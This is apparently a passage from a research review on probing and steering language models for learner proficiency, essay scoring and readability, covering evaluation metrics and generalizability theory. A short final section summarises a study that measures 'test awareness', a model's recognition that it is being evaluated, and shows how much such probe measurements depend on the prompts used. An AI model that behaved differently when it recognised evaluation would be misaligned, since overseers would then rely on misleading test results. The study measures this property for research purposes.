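Part of the difficulty for any method is the narrower range of levels in most single corpora, and a simple model gives an idea of how much this lowers QWK. Assume that each prediction is the true level plus a random error with variance s², and let v be the variance of the levels in the test set. Then

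QWK = 2v / (2v + s²)

In the pool, v is 1.21, so a QWK of 0.587 implies that s² is 1.70. The last column below keeps s² at that value and changes only v. The table also lists what remains in the training data when each corpus is left out:

| Corpus left out | Same language in training? | Similar labelling in training? | Variance of levels | QWK implied by the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAEBUC (Arabic) | No | Yes | 0.42 | 0.33 |
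| MERLIN (Czech) | No | Yes | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| CEFR-ASAG (English) | Yes | Yes | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| ICLE500 (English) | Yes | No | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| ELLE (Estonian) | No | Unknown | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| MERLIN (German) | No | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| MERLIN (Italian) | No | Yes | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| COPLE2 (Portuguese) | Yes | No | 1.96 | 0.70 |
| PEAPL2 (Portuguese) | Yes | No | 1.27 | 0.60 |

The implied scores average 0.49. On this model, the narrower range of levels would account for almost half of the fall, without any loss in what the probe can detect. The estimate is rough because real errors probably differ in size between corpora.

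A probe can also score better on the random split by recognising the corpus. Suppose a probe could identify only which corpus a text came from, and always predicted that corpus's average level, rounded to the nearest level. It would predict B2 for ICLE500, A2 for MERLIN's Italian texts and B1 for everything else. Its QWK would be 0.23 over the whole pool but 0 within any single corpus, because it gives every text in a corpus the same level. Part of the 0.587 may therefore reflect corpus recognition rather than proficiency, which supports Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's explanation.

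A researcher could remove this incentive before training by subtracting each corpus's average hidden state from its texts' hidden states, and its average level from their levels. The probe could then learn only from differences between texts in the same corpus. If a probe trained this way transferred better, the hidden states already contained the information, and the earlier probes had relied on something easier to use. Poor transfer by one set of probes therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

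Different labelling standards also lower a probe's score, and the nine tests could help to separate their effect from that of a change of language. When Czech is left out, the probe is tested on a new language but has trained on the same type of examination, because the German and Italian parts of MERLIN remain in the training data. When PEAPL2 is left out, the probe has still trained on Portuguese, but not on labels taken from a writer's course. If probes did well on MERLIN and badly on PEAPL2, labelling would be the more likely cause, while the opposite result would suggest that the change of language was responsible. Vajjala and Rama's scores of 0.61 and 0.64 suggest that a change of language within MERLIN need not lower scores much, though they used different predictors.

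### A shifted scale or a lost order

A low QWK can mean that a probe no longer ranks texts correctly, or that it ranks them correctly but places them too high or too low on the scale. Imagine a held-out corpus with ten texts each at A2, B1 and B2, and four probes:

| Probe | Predictions for A2, B1 and B2 texts | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level too high | B1, B2, C1 | 0.57 | 1 |
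| Two levels too high | B2, C1, C2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Compressed | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 (all round to B1) | 0 | 1 |
| Random | Unrelated to the level | about 0 | about 0 |

The compressed probe has the same QWK as the random one, although it orders the levels perfectly.

Shifts of this kind are likely in a new corpus. Suppose that every text in it has some vector m added to its hidden state, because of its language or writing task. The linear probe then predicts

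w·(h + m) + b = (w·h + b) + w·m

so every prediction moves by the same amount, w·m. Nothing in the training data forces w·m to be zero for a corpus that the probe has never seen. The order of the texts stays the same.

Rank correlation, calculated within each held-out corpus from the unrounded predictions, would separate these cases. A high rank correlation with a low QWK would mean that the probe transfers but needs recalibrating, and a few dozen graded texts from the new corpus might be enough for that. If both are low, the probe also ranks the texts poorly. Ranking the texts of all nine corpora together would not work, because differences in the shifts would mix up the order again. Rank correlation also tends to be lower in a corpus with few levels, so the natural comparison is with a probe trained on part of the same corpus.

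Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report QWK and F1, which both depend on predicting the right level, but they also look at how the predictions are distributed. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the linear probe's predictions for held-out corpora spread out sharply after about layer 25, and many fell below A1 or above the top level. When they rescaled the predictions so that the lowest became A1 and the highest the top level, the predicted levels were spread almost evenly over the scale. They infer that the later layers contain no linear representation of proficiency that generalises, and suggest that the model changes from a linear to a non-linear representation around that depth.

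An even spread of predictions does not show whether the better texts got the higher scores. A probe that kept the order but stretched the scale would also produce a flatter distribution. The spread may even come from the ridge penalty, which Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan kept the same at every layer. Hidden states often contain larger numbers in later layers, so the probe can fit the labels there with smaller weights. The same penalty then constrains the probe less, and it may make extreme predictions on unfamiliar texts. Choosing the penalty separately for each layer, using only the training corpora, would test this explanation.

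### Estonian and Arabic

With a network regression probe on the same Qwen model, the two lowest held-out scores in the final layer were for Estonian and Arabic, the only non-Indo-European languages in the study. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the model may represent proficiency differently in these two languages, and warn that tools based on such probes could disadvantage people learning them. They say they have too few languages to establish a general trend.

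The Arabic and Estonian corpora differ from the others in more than language. In the Arabic corpus, 191 of the 209 texts are at B1 or B2, so a low QWK is likely whatever the model represents. The Estonian texts cover a wider range, but their levels may come from the examination the writer passed, which is not exactly how levels were assigned in any other corpus in the study. Probes for held-out corpora were also generally least reliable at the final layer.

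Poor transfer can also be hard to interpret because a probe may fail even on the language it was trained on. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 17 languages and tested each probe on the other 16. The more two languages differed in syntax, the worse the transfer, with a correlation of −0.66. But in four languages the probes did no better than chance (50%) even on their own language. Accuracy for Arabic was 49.7%.

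A probe can transfer to another language only if it works in the language it was trained on. The other languages where probes failed this basic test include Hindi and Urdu, which are both Indo-European, so language family doesn't reliably predict where probes will fail. For the proficiency probes, the first check is how well a probe trained on some of the Arabic essays predicts proficiency in the rest.

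### Embedding models and chat models

All seven models in the proficiency study are embedding models, which developers train to give texts with related meanings similar vectors. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan write that the Qwen models were trained so that the final token's hidden state captures similarity in meaning, given an instruction. Such training could make the vectors for an A2 letter and a C1 letter about the same holiday more similar, and the vectors for letters on different topics less similar. It would then be especially easy for a probe to learn to predict proficiency from topic.

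Unlike embedding models, chat models have to produce a suitable reply, so a chat model that answers learners might represent how much they are likely to understand. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite research suggesting that models come to represent texts in more similar ways as they improve. This suggests their results could extend to other models, but it is only indirect evidence about proficiency. A direct test would repeat the held-out corpus experiment on a chat model and an embedding model built from the same base model.

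### The same problems in 21 languages

Probes for problem difficulty, another graded property, do transfer well between languages when the texts are translations of one another. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) took about 4,000 problems from the AMC mathematics competition and had GPT-5.1 translate them from English into 20 other languages. Each translation kept the original problem's difficulty score, which was based on how often people solved it. They trained each ridge regression probe on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested it on the remaining 1,000 in every language, so no test problem appeared in the training data in any language.

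The table gives rank correlations at the best layer, averaged over languages or pairs of languages:

| Model | Number of layers | Same language | Different language | Best layer, same language | Best layer, different language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.797 | 0.761 | 12 | 6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.805 | 0.771 | 23 | 9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.822 | 0.783 | 30 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.849 | 0.783 | 14 | 9 |

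Changing the language lowers the correlation by only 4% to 8% if the researcher picks a suitable layer. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, using the layer that is best within a language lowers the correlation for other languages by 0.177, to about 0.61. By contrast, using the layer that is best for transfer lowers the correlation within a language by only 0.014 in that model, and by 0.015 or less in all four models.

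Civelli and colleagues conclude that models first form an estimate of difficulty that is common to all languages and later make it language-specific. The transfer results support the first part. The evidence that the later estimate is more accurate is weak, because the gain is small and the best layer by definition can't do worse than any other. "Late" also describes the LLaMA models better than Qwen3-8B, whose best layer within a language is the 14th of 36.

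The layer pattern may help explain the earlier failures with proficiency. Rama and Vajjala used hidden states from multilingual BERT's last layer, where language-specific information may have been strongest. For the Qwen embedding model, linear probes became unstable on held-out corpora only in later layers. Researchers who want a probe to work in a new language should therefore start with the early and middle layers, even if a later layer does slightly better on familiar texts.

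### What translation holds constant

The difficulty study avoids most of the problems of comparing learner corpora because it uses the same 1,000 test problems in every language. Each problem keeps its structure and difficulty score when translated, so the range of scores and the standard behind them stay the same. If a probe trained on German problems does worse in Thai, the cause must be the translation or the model's handling of Thai. By contrast, a proficiency probe may do worse on PEAPL2 because of differences in the writing tasks, the learners, the spread of levels or the basis of the labels.

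Civelli and colleagues also used rank correlation, which is more lenient than QWK because it ignores any shift that a new language adds to all the predictions. If a difficulty probe overrated every Thai problem by the same amount, its rank correlation would not change, but QWK would count the shift as error. Some of the apparent contrast between difficulty and proficiency could therefore disappear if both studies reported rank correlation.

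Translation also preserves some shortcuts. Numbers, equations and other notation look much the same in all 21 languages, and harder competition problems may contain more of them. A probe could use these cues in every language without relying on a deeper estimate of difficulty. In English, a baseline that used only a problem's words reached a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty. Civelli and colleagues argue that the strong transfer shows their signal is more than a by-product of surface features of language, but they report no surface baseline. Comparing the probe with a baseline that counted only digits and symbols would show how much of the transfer needs the hidden states.

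An automatic measure of translation quality rated the Swahili translations at 0.61 and the others at 0.75 or higher. Civelli and colleagues take the probe's good transfer to all the languages as a sign that the translations preserved the problems' difficulty. But the probe may transfer well because it gets much of its information from the notation, which a poor translation would leave intact. The difficulty scores are based on how people did on the original problems, so nobody has checked whether a clumsy translation makes a problem harder.

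The same method doesn't work for proficiency. If a language model translated a B1 learner's German letter into Portuguese, the wrong verb endings would have no exact counterpart, and the model would probably write correct Portuguese. Even a human translator who tried to keep the errors would have to decide which Portuguese errors a B1 learner makes, and the probe would then measure the translator's theory of proficiency. A proficiency level describes a person's command of one language, and the same person may be at B1 in German and A1 in Portuguese.

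Researchers can hold the assessment constant by giving learners of several languages the same writing tasks and time limits, training the raters together on one set of criteria, and selecting texts so that each language has the same spread of levels. Much of what changes between the nine corpora would then stay the same, and a fall in a probe's score could be attributed more confidently to the language. Of the existing corpora, MERLIN comes closest to this, with examinations in three languages and a common set of rating criteria, although few of its Italian texts are above B1.

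## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe that worked in every language could still be reading information that the model never uses. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a simpler example, using sequences from a process that switches between conditions the model can't observe. Predicting these sequences well requires a running estimate of the current condition. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a probe recovered the ideal estimate with high accuracy. But replacing the hidden state with one from another sequence did not change the model's predictions to match that sequence's estimate. A model could likewise work out a learner's level as it reads without using it.

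### Judging a text and writing one

A model can use information about proficiency to judge a text or to write one, and it may represent proficiency differently for the two purposes. Suppose the marks it gives depend on a direction u, while the difficulty of its own writing depends on a direction v at right angles to u. A probe trained on graded essays could find u and predict the examiners' levels well, but adding u while the model writes would not make its text easier or harder. To show that both uses draw on one representation, a researcher would have to find a direction from graded texts and then show that steering with it changes the difficulty of the model's own writing.

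"Writing at A1" is also ambiguous, because it can mean writing for A1 learners or writing like them. Tutors writing for A1 learners and the learners themselves both use short sentences and common words, but the tutors make no mistakes, while the learners get many verb endings wrong. A direction calculated from learner texts will include these errors, so steering a tutor along it towards A1 might produce bad Spanish instead of simple Spanish. Most research on controlling the level of generated text is about writing for learners, while most probing research uses texts by learners.

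### Marks and traits in 25 models

Huang and colleagues tested directly whether models use information about separate traits when they judge a text. They gave 25 base models 75 responses to BESTEP, a test of academic English for college students in Taiwan. Human raters had given each response a holistic score. The models have between 0.13 and 10.3 billion parameters and were trained to continue text, but not to follow instructions.

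They first trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the human score, leaving out one response at a time and predicting its score from the others. They measured success with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The table gives the results at each model's best layer:

| | Short answers | Emails | Essays |
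|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 47 | 117 | 214 |
| Number of responses | 21 | 24 | 30 |
| Average peak R² | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Lowest and highest model | 0.01–0.70 | 0.41–0.88 | 0.61–0.86 |
| Models better than chance | 9 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The R² values are somewhat too high, because Huang and colleagues chose the best of 16 to 42 layers using the same responses they used to calculate R². The last row accounts for this choice by comparing the probes with probes trained on shuffled scores. This comparison rules out success by chance, but the probes could still be relying on a shortcut such as text length.

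But length can't explain their trait directions. They took the 26 responses with high scores and had Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, rewrite each one four times, once for each trait that examiners score in the writing task. Each rewrite was supposed to damage one trait and keep the length within 10% of the original. This produced 104 damaged versions. In one response, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" in the grammar version and "Three tuors will be given" in the spelling version.

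Two trained raters correctly named the damaged trait in every pair. They knew that only one trait was damaged in each pair, so their success shows that the damage was recognisable, but it doesn't show that the other traits were untouched. The spelling version in the example also lost the capital letters at the start of some sentences, which a grammar direction could pick up.

To test whether the traits had directions of their own, Huang and colleagues calculated how similar each direction was to the same trait's direction in other writing tasks. They then subtracted its average similarity to other traits' directions in the same task. This is essentially Campbell and Fiske's comparison, with the writing task as the method. The difference in cosine was 0.61 for essays, 0.37 for emails and −0.22 for short answers. In essays and emails, a grammar direction resembles another task's grammar direction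 more than it resembles the vocabulary direction from the same task.

That is better discriminant evidence than Chi and colleagues found in school essays, probably because damaging one trait at a time removes most of the correlation between traits. The evidence covers only the four traits that examiners score in more than one task. In short answers, the directions for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable after a correction for noise, but each is based on only five pairs of texts. The most distinct pair was grammar and argument relevance, with a cosine of −0.10.

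### Steering the mark

Huang and colleagues then added these directions to the hidden states at one layer while the models read the grading prompt. They measured the change in the expected mark, which is the average of the possible marks weighted by the model's probabilities. For example, a model that splits its probability equally between 3 and 4 has an expected mark of 3.5. They reasoned that if a model controls the traits separately, the grammar direction should raise the expected mark of an essay with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction does.

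Steering with the directions for five of the six traits raised the expected mark by 0.17 to 0.36 points when the essay was damaged in the same trait. The sixth direction, for argument relevance, had no detectable effect. On average, the matching direction raised the mark by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74% of the matching direction's effect. Huang and colleagues would have counted an advantage of more than 0.05 points or 10% as meaningful.

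Noise in the directions, or overlap between them, could hide a larger advantage. Their checks for this gave the following results:

| Comparison | Advantage of the matching direction (points) | Share of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| All directions and models | 0.0074 | 1.74% |
| Most reliable quarter of the directions | 0.065 | 8.3% |
| After removing the axis that all traits in a task share | 0.0064 | about 5% |
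| After removing the overlap between the two directions compared | 0.013 | about 4.5% |
| Seven models that agree best with human raters | 0.011 | 1.9% |

A direction is reliable here if two random halves of the text pairs give nearly the same direction. In the most reliable quarter, the matching directions had an effect of 0.670 points and the mismatched directions had an effect of 0.605. The difference of 0.065 exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so better directions might show more specific control. Still, the mismatched directions achieved 90% of the matching directions' effect.

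When Huang and colleagues removed the axis shared by all traits, the remaining directions lowered the mark slightly, about as much as a random direction did. When they removed only the overlap between two directions, the remainders raised the mark by 0.19 and 0.18 points more than a random direction did. They conclude that most of the original effect came from a component common to all the traits.

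The evidence for separate directions and the evidence for a shared effect come partly from different traits. Argument relevance has one of the most distinct directions, but that direction doesn't change the mark. The directions for grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and spelling all change it, but they overlap more. None of the ten possible comparisons among these four traits showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction, although individual comparisons are imprecise. For grammar against vocabulary, the data are compatible with anything from a 0.02-point disadvantage to a 0.11-point advantage.

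Huang and colleagues also steered with the direction from their probe for the holistic score. It raised the mark by 0.13 points, less than the trait directions did, and spelling had the strongest effect. They suggest that the models' marks may depend more on surface features than on the quality signal the probe detects. The holistic direction may also have had less effect because it came from a probe, while the trait directions came from differences in averages. Sadeghi and Becker found that directions closer to a difference in averages steer better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what each direction represents.

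The models were also poor at grading. Their marks had a median correlation of 0.41 with the human scores, and only seven models reached 0.6. All the models received the same grading prompt, and each direction is based on at most twelve pairs of texts from one examination. The results could differ in larger models or in models trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the systems that examination boards use.

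### Merged traits or a halo

Huang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the shared effect. The first is that the model merges traits that the test distinguishes, so it registers an improvement in any of them as a better text. The second is that the model reproduces the halo effect in human marking, where a rater's overall impression influences the marks for every trait. These base models had no training on BESTEP marks, so under the second explanation they must have learned the pattern from graded essays and teachers' comments in their general training text.

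There is a third possibility, because the experiment measures one overall mark. Consider a scorer that represents grammar and vocabulary on separate axes and adds them up. Suppose that the grammar direction raises its mark by 0.3 points and the vocabulary direction by 0.2, whichever essay it is reading:

| Damaged trait | Matching direction | Mismatched direction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
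| Vocabulary | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

A matching direction has no advantage on average, even though the scorer keeps the traits perfectly separate. It would have one only if repairing a damaged trait counted for more than improving an intact one.

The check that removes the shared axis has the same weakness. If the two directions are at right angles and the shared axis is their average, removing it from the grammar direction leaves half the grammar direction minus half the vocabulary direction. Adding this raises the mark by (0.3 − 0.2)/2 = 0.05 points. Adding what remains of the vocabulary direction lowers the mark by 0.05 points, so the effects again average zero. The steering result is good evidence that trait directions don't give independent control over the overall mark, but much weaker evidence that the models merge the traits.

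Huang and colleagues recorded the hidden states just before the model would write its mark, which adds to the ambiguity. If damaging any trait lowers the mark the model is about to give, every trait direction will include a component for "higher mark", and adding that component will raise the mark of any essay.

Separate marks for each trait would help to decide, but the BESTEP responses have only holistic scores. Raters who don't know which trait was damaged could mark the 104 versions, with some raters marking all the traits and others marking only one. The models could give trait marks too. For an essay with damaged grammar, the readings predict these changes in the vocabulary mark:

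| Reading | Raters who mark only vocabulary | Raters who mark every trait | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model merges the traits | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| The model reproduces a halo | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| The model separates the traits and adds them up | Little change | Either | Little change |

If the vocabulary mark fell even among raters who marked only vocabulary, the edit probably damaged the vocabulary too, or the errors influenced those raters as well. Steering could then test more sharply than before whether the model controls grammar and vocabulary separately. If it does, steering along the grammar direction should raise the grammar mark more than the vocabulary mark.

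### Essay scoring neurons

Hidden states combine the activity of many neurons, the individual units of a network. In *From Texts to Scores*, Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) searched eight language models for single neurons that track essay quality, using two collections of English essays and one of Portuguese. They report "essay scoring neurons" whose activity correlates strongly with essay scores and whose behaviour is sensitive to targeted intervention.

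The correlation alone is weak evidence of a scoring mechanism. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so some will correlate with any set of scores by chance, and others may correlate because they track essay length. The sensitivity to intervention is stronger evidence, but its importance depends on what the intervention changes. If a neuron contributes to scoring, changing its activity should move the model's mark in a predictable direction, and by more than changing other, equally active neurons would.

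Zuo and colleagues found that the scoring neurons lie in deeper layers when essays are longer. But for the BESTEP responses, the signal for the human score tended to peak in later layers for the shortest task, whose peak was the latest or second-latest of the three in 23 of the 25 models. The two findings may be compatible, since one concerns single neurons and the other whole hidden states. The peak for short answers is also uncertain, because the probe beat chance on them in only nine of the 25 models.

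The probing results agree with the earlier work on school essays. Linear probes recovered essay quality almost as well as non-linear ones, and the probes partly transferred to new writing tasks despite differences in how raters marked the tasks.

### Tutors that drift from the requested level

The simplest way to make a model write at a given level is to ask for that level in the prompt. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan tested how long such a prompt keeps working. They told four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to tutor a Spanish learner at A1, B1 or C1, and included the CEFR's general description of the level. Each model also played the learner, with a separate chat history. Each of the 360 conversations began with "Hola" and ran for nine turns.

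At first, the tutors' A1 messages were the easiest by three Spanish readability formulas and their C1 messages the hardest, as intended. As the conversations continued, the messages became harder at all three levels and the gaps between levels shrank. Message length showed the same pattern. The levels differed less clearly in grammatical complexity, and in two of the models they were hard to tell apart by this measure from the start.

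The move from greetings to real topics could explain why the messages became harder, but not why the levels converged. The simulated learner might explain the convergence. Its instructions described it only as a student learning Spanish, without giving a level, so it may have written fluent Spanish to an A1 tutor, which then adapted to it. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge this possibility but expect similar results with human learners, because models have also drifted from their instructions in conversations with real users on other subjects.

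Even the early differences may not match the requested levels. By one formula, the C1 messages were 12 to 17 points harder than the A1 messages, but the hardest average still corresponded to text for Spanish schoolchildren. The models can apparently make text easier or harder without reaching the requested CEFR level.

When a model drifts from the requested level, that level may still be decodable from its hidden states at the ninth turn, in which case the model has the information but no longer uses it enough. Alternatively, the recent conversation may have replaced the requested level with an estimate of how well the learner writes. A researcher could distinguish these cases by varying the requested level and the level of the learner's messages independently, and training a separate probe to predict each.

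### Controlling difficulty from outside

*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025) compared four ways of keeping Japanese conversation at a learner's level. The first was a short prompt that named the level. The second was a longer prompt with a description of the level, a sample dialogue and 100 familiar expressions. The third had the model write five replies and chose the one with the fewest words above the learner's level.

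The fourth, called FUDGE, uses a small classifier that predicts the level of a sentence before it is complete. At every token, the system combines two scores for each possible continuation:

combined score = (1 − λ) × language model's score + λ × classifier's score

With λ = 0, the classifier has no influence. Higher values favour words likely to keep the sentence at the target level. Jin and colleagues used λ = 0.8 in their user study because fluency fell sharply above 0.9.

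Six university students, most of them at A1 or A2, talked to all four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. They marked every word they didn't understand and said whether they had understood each reply as a whole:

| Method | Replies understood | Unknown words | Naturalness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 39.4% | 17.2% | 5.7 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 11.0% | 6.5 |
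| Best of five replies | 58.3% | 12.1% | 7.5 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 8.0% | 7.3 |

The prompted versions drifted towards harder language, as the Spanish tutors had, but FUDGE kept the share of unknown words low throughout. The percentages are imprecise because there were only six students, but the difference between 39.4% and 83.3% is large enough to take seriously. FUDGE also controlled difficulty best in simulated conversations across five Japanese proficiency levels.

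FUDGE works even if the large model has no representation of proficiency, because the classifier supplies the information about levels. It is useful for tutoring, but its success is not evidence about the large model's hidden states. Fine-tuning results are similarly hard to interpret. *Taming CATS* (2026) trains models to simplify text to a target readability level, given as a special token. The models could succeed because of what they learned in that training rather than anything they represented before.

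### Steering readability

Steering acts on the hidden states themselves. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, applied it to the readability of summaries. They calculated a direction from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in how simple they were, and added it while the model wrote. The table gives the average complexity of news summaries by a Llama model with one billion parameters, where higher numbers mean harder text:

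| Method | Towards complex | No change | Towards simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 6.69 | 6.00 | 5.40 |

Steering simplified the summaries about as much as prompting did, but was less effective at making them complex. Doubling the steering strength towards "simple" made the summaries harder to read again on average and doubled the spread between them. At still higher strengths, the models repeated themselves and invented facts. In larger models, prompting was as effective as steering, and combining the two gave the strongest control.

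Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, steered "conceptual complexity", which ranges from explanations for novices to explanations for specialists. They were concerned that a direction from two sets of texts also picks up differences in content. So they trained a small set of extra weights to make the model write in one style and compared its hidden states with and without those weights on the same input. They then filtered out components that varied from text to text. The table gives difficulty scores, with 10 as the maximum, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

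| How they calculated the direction | Steered towards complex | Steered towards simple |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages, without averaging over tokens | 5.37 | 4.18 |
| Difference in averages, averaging over tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging over a text's tokens. Averaging also suits proficiency, because a proficiency level describes a whole text. The simple explanations scored lower on scientific accuracy than the complex ones (6.85 versus 8.59). In a Llama model, the scores were 4.06 and 7.44.

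These results show that adding a direction can change how difficult a model's text is, which a probe can't show, but they don't establish that the direction represents proficiency. Wang and colleagues also used readability formulas, which rise with features such as sentence and word length, so a direction that made sentences longer would score well. Such formulas can also be poor measures of whether learners understand a text. In the Japanese conversations, Jin and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.17 between a readability formula and whether the students understood a reply.

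Steering several aspects of a text at once raises the same problem as the BESTEP traits. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) uses three directions to make computer code more readable. It argues that calculating each direction independently isn't enough for stable control, so it makes them orthogonal. Orthogonal directions don't overlap, but the same part of the model may still respond to all three.

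### Why a direction works on some texts and fails on others

A direction that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which steering weakened, failed or reversed on some inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the causes using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun computed the steering vectors with the usual difference in averages.

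Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the individual training pairs agreed on a direction. The arithmetic suggests why. Scale the difference between the two hidden states in every pair to length 1, and let c be the average cosine between these differences. With many pairs, the average cosine between a single difference and the overall direction is

√c

A typical pair has a cosine of 0.71 with the overall direction if c is 0.5, but only 0.32 if c is 0.1. At 0.1, most of the steering goes into changes that the text doesn't need.

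Proficiency may well have this problem. Ana writes complex sentences with many errors and Ben writes simple ones with few, so Ana might reach B2 by making fewer errors and Ben by writing more complex sentences. If these changes correspond to directions at right angles, their average will have a cosine of 0.71 with each. Steering along the average would also make Ana's already complex sentences more complex and reduce Ben's already infrequent errors.

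Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the hidden states for a behaviour and its opposite overlapped less along the steering direction. The hidden states for neighbouring CEFR levels probably overlap a lot, since even trained raters confuse those levels. A direction computed from A1 and C1 texts should separate those two levels better, but it may miss what distinguishes B1 from B2.

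Different prompts for the same behaviour produced different directions, which steered the model about equally well. A direction that steers successfully therefore may not be the one the model itself uses to represent the property. Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single straight direction can't approximate. The findings fit that explanation but don't establish it, because they are correlations across behaviours in one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat.

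Steering in the right direction can still fail if the strength is wrong. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) presents evidence that hidden states lie in basins, regions where the model tends to correct small disturbances. A push that is too weak may leave the hidden state in its original basin, and one that is too strong may carry it past the intended basin. In experiments that steered a model between English and Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each input worked better than using a single tuned strength, especially on tokens unlike those used for tuning.

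Two languages are much further apart than two proficiency levels, so it is uncertain whether levels form basins. If they do, applying a direction at a fixed strength could move one B1 text to B2, leave another unchanged and make a third incoherent. Huang and colleagues applied the direction for argument relevance at four fixed strengths and found no detectable effect on the BESTEP marks. This may be because the strengths were fixed, so the result doesn't establish that the models ignore whether an argument is relevant.

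## What a convincing test would have to include

Huang and colleagues steered 25 models, but they used one grading prompt and responses to one examination. They acknowledge that other prompts might have given different results. A probe's readings may depend on choices like these as well as on what it is supposed to measure, a problem for which educational testing has a theory.

### Where the variation in a score comes from

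Generalizability theory (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972) divides the variance in scores by source. One source is the object of measurement, usually the test taker. Others are facets, which are conditions that could have been different, such as the writing task or the rater. The rest are interactions between these sources, as when some test takers do better on a letter and others on an essay.

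Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, illustrates the theory with an invented writing test. The variance between people is 0.25, the interaction of person and task contributes 0.15, and the interaction of person and rater contributes 0.04. A remainder of 0.12 covers everything else that affects how people rank. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in people's average marks that reflects real differences between them. With t writing tasks and r raters, it is

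coefficient = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15/t + 0.04/r + 0.12/(t × r))

Three tasks and two raters give a coefficient of 0.74. One task and six raters also produce six marks per person, but the coefficient is only 0.59. Adding more raters could not raise it above 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63, because a person who happens to suit the one task gets higher marks from every rater.

This coefficient measures how well the marks rank people. Placing someone at B1 also depends on how hard the tasks are and how strict the raters are. The index of dependability counts differences in difficulty and strictness as error, so it is lower, at 0.68 for three tasks and two raters.

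### More texts or more prompts

The object of measurement can also be a language model. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of several models encodes proficiency best and gives each one a score, such as its probe's QWK. The prompt and the set of texts are now facets. With k prompts and n sets of texts,

coefficient = M / (M + P/k + T/n + R/(k × n))

where M is the variance between models, P comes from the interaction of model and prompt, T from the interaction of model and texts, and R is the remainder. If M = 1, P = 3, T = 0.2 and R = 0.8, the results are:

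| Prompts | Sets of texts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.75 |

Using ten prompts instead of one triples the coefficient, even with a single set of texts. Using a hundred times as many texts with one prompt barely raises it, because all the texts share that prompt's effect.

### Thirty-six prompt pairs for one concept

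*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found this situation in research on test awareness, a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it. The usual method takes the average hidden state for prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average for prompts that describe ordinary use. The model's score is how well the resulting direction separates new examples of the two kinds. Of two earlier studies that compared these scores with model size, one found a positive relationship and the other a negative one.

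Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. It ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and both earlier results lie within this range. The same description of a supervised trial gave 0.94 when paired with an agent halfway through a user's job, and −0.82 when paired with a private everyday chat.

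The trend with model size is repeatable for a given prompt pair, even though other pairs reverse it and a correlation across four models would normally be too noisy to interpret. When Noël split the scoring examples in half and recalculated each pair's trend, the trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples.

The directions also depended on the prompts. Two directions from the same prompt pair, calculated on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37.

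Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The coefficient for one prompt pair and one set of examples was 0.018. Unlimited examples would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs with the study's four sets of examples would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that about nine prompt pairs would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80 if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest.

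These figures are imprecise because they come from only four models. In two other model families, the models' share was 3.2% and 13.1%. In every family, the interaction of model and prompt had a larger share than the models did.

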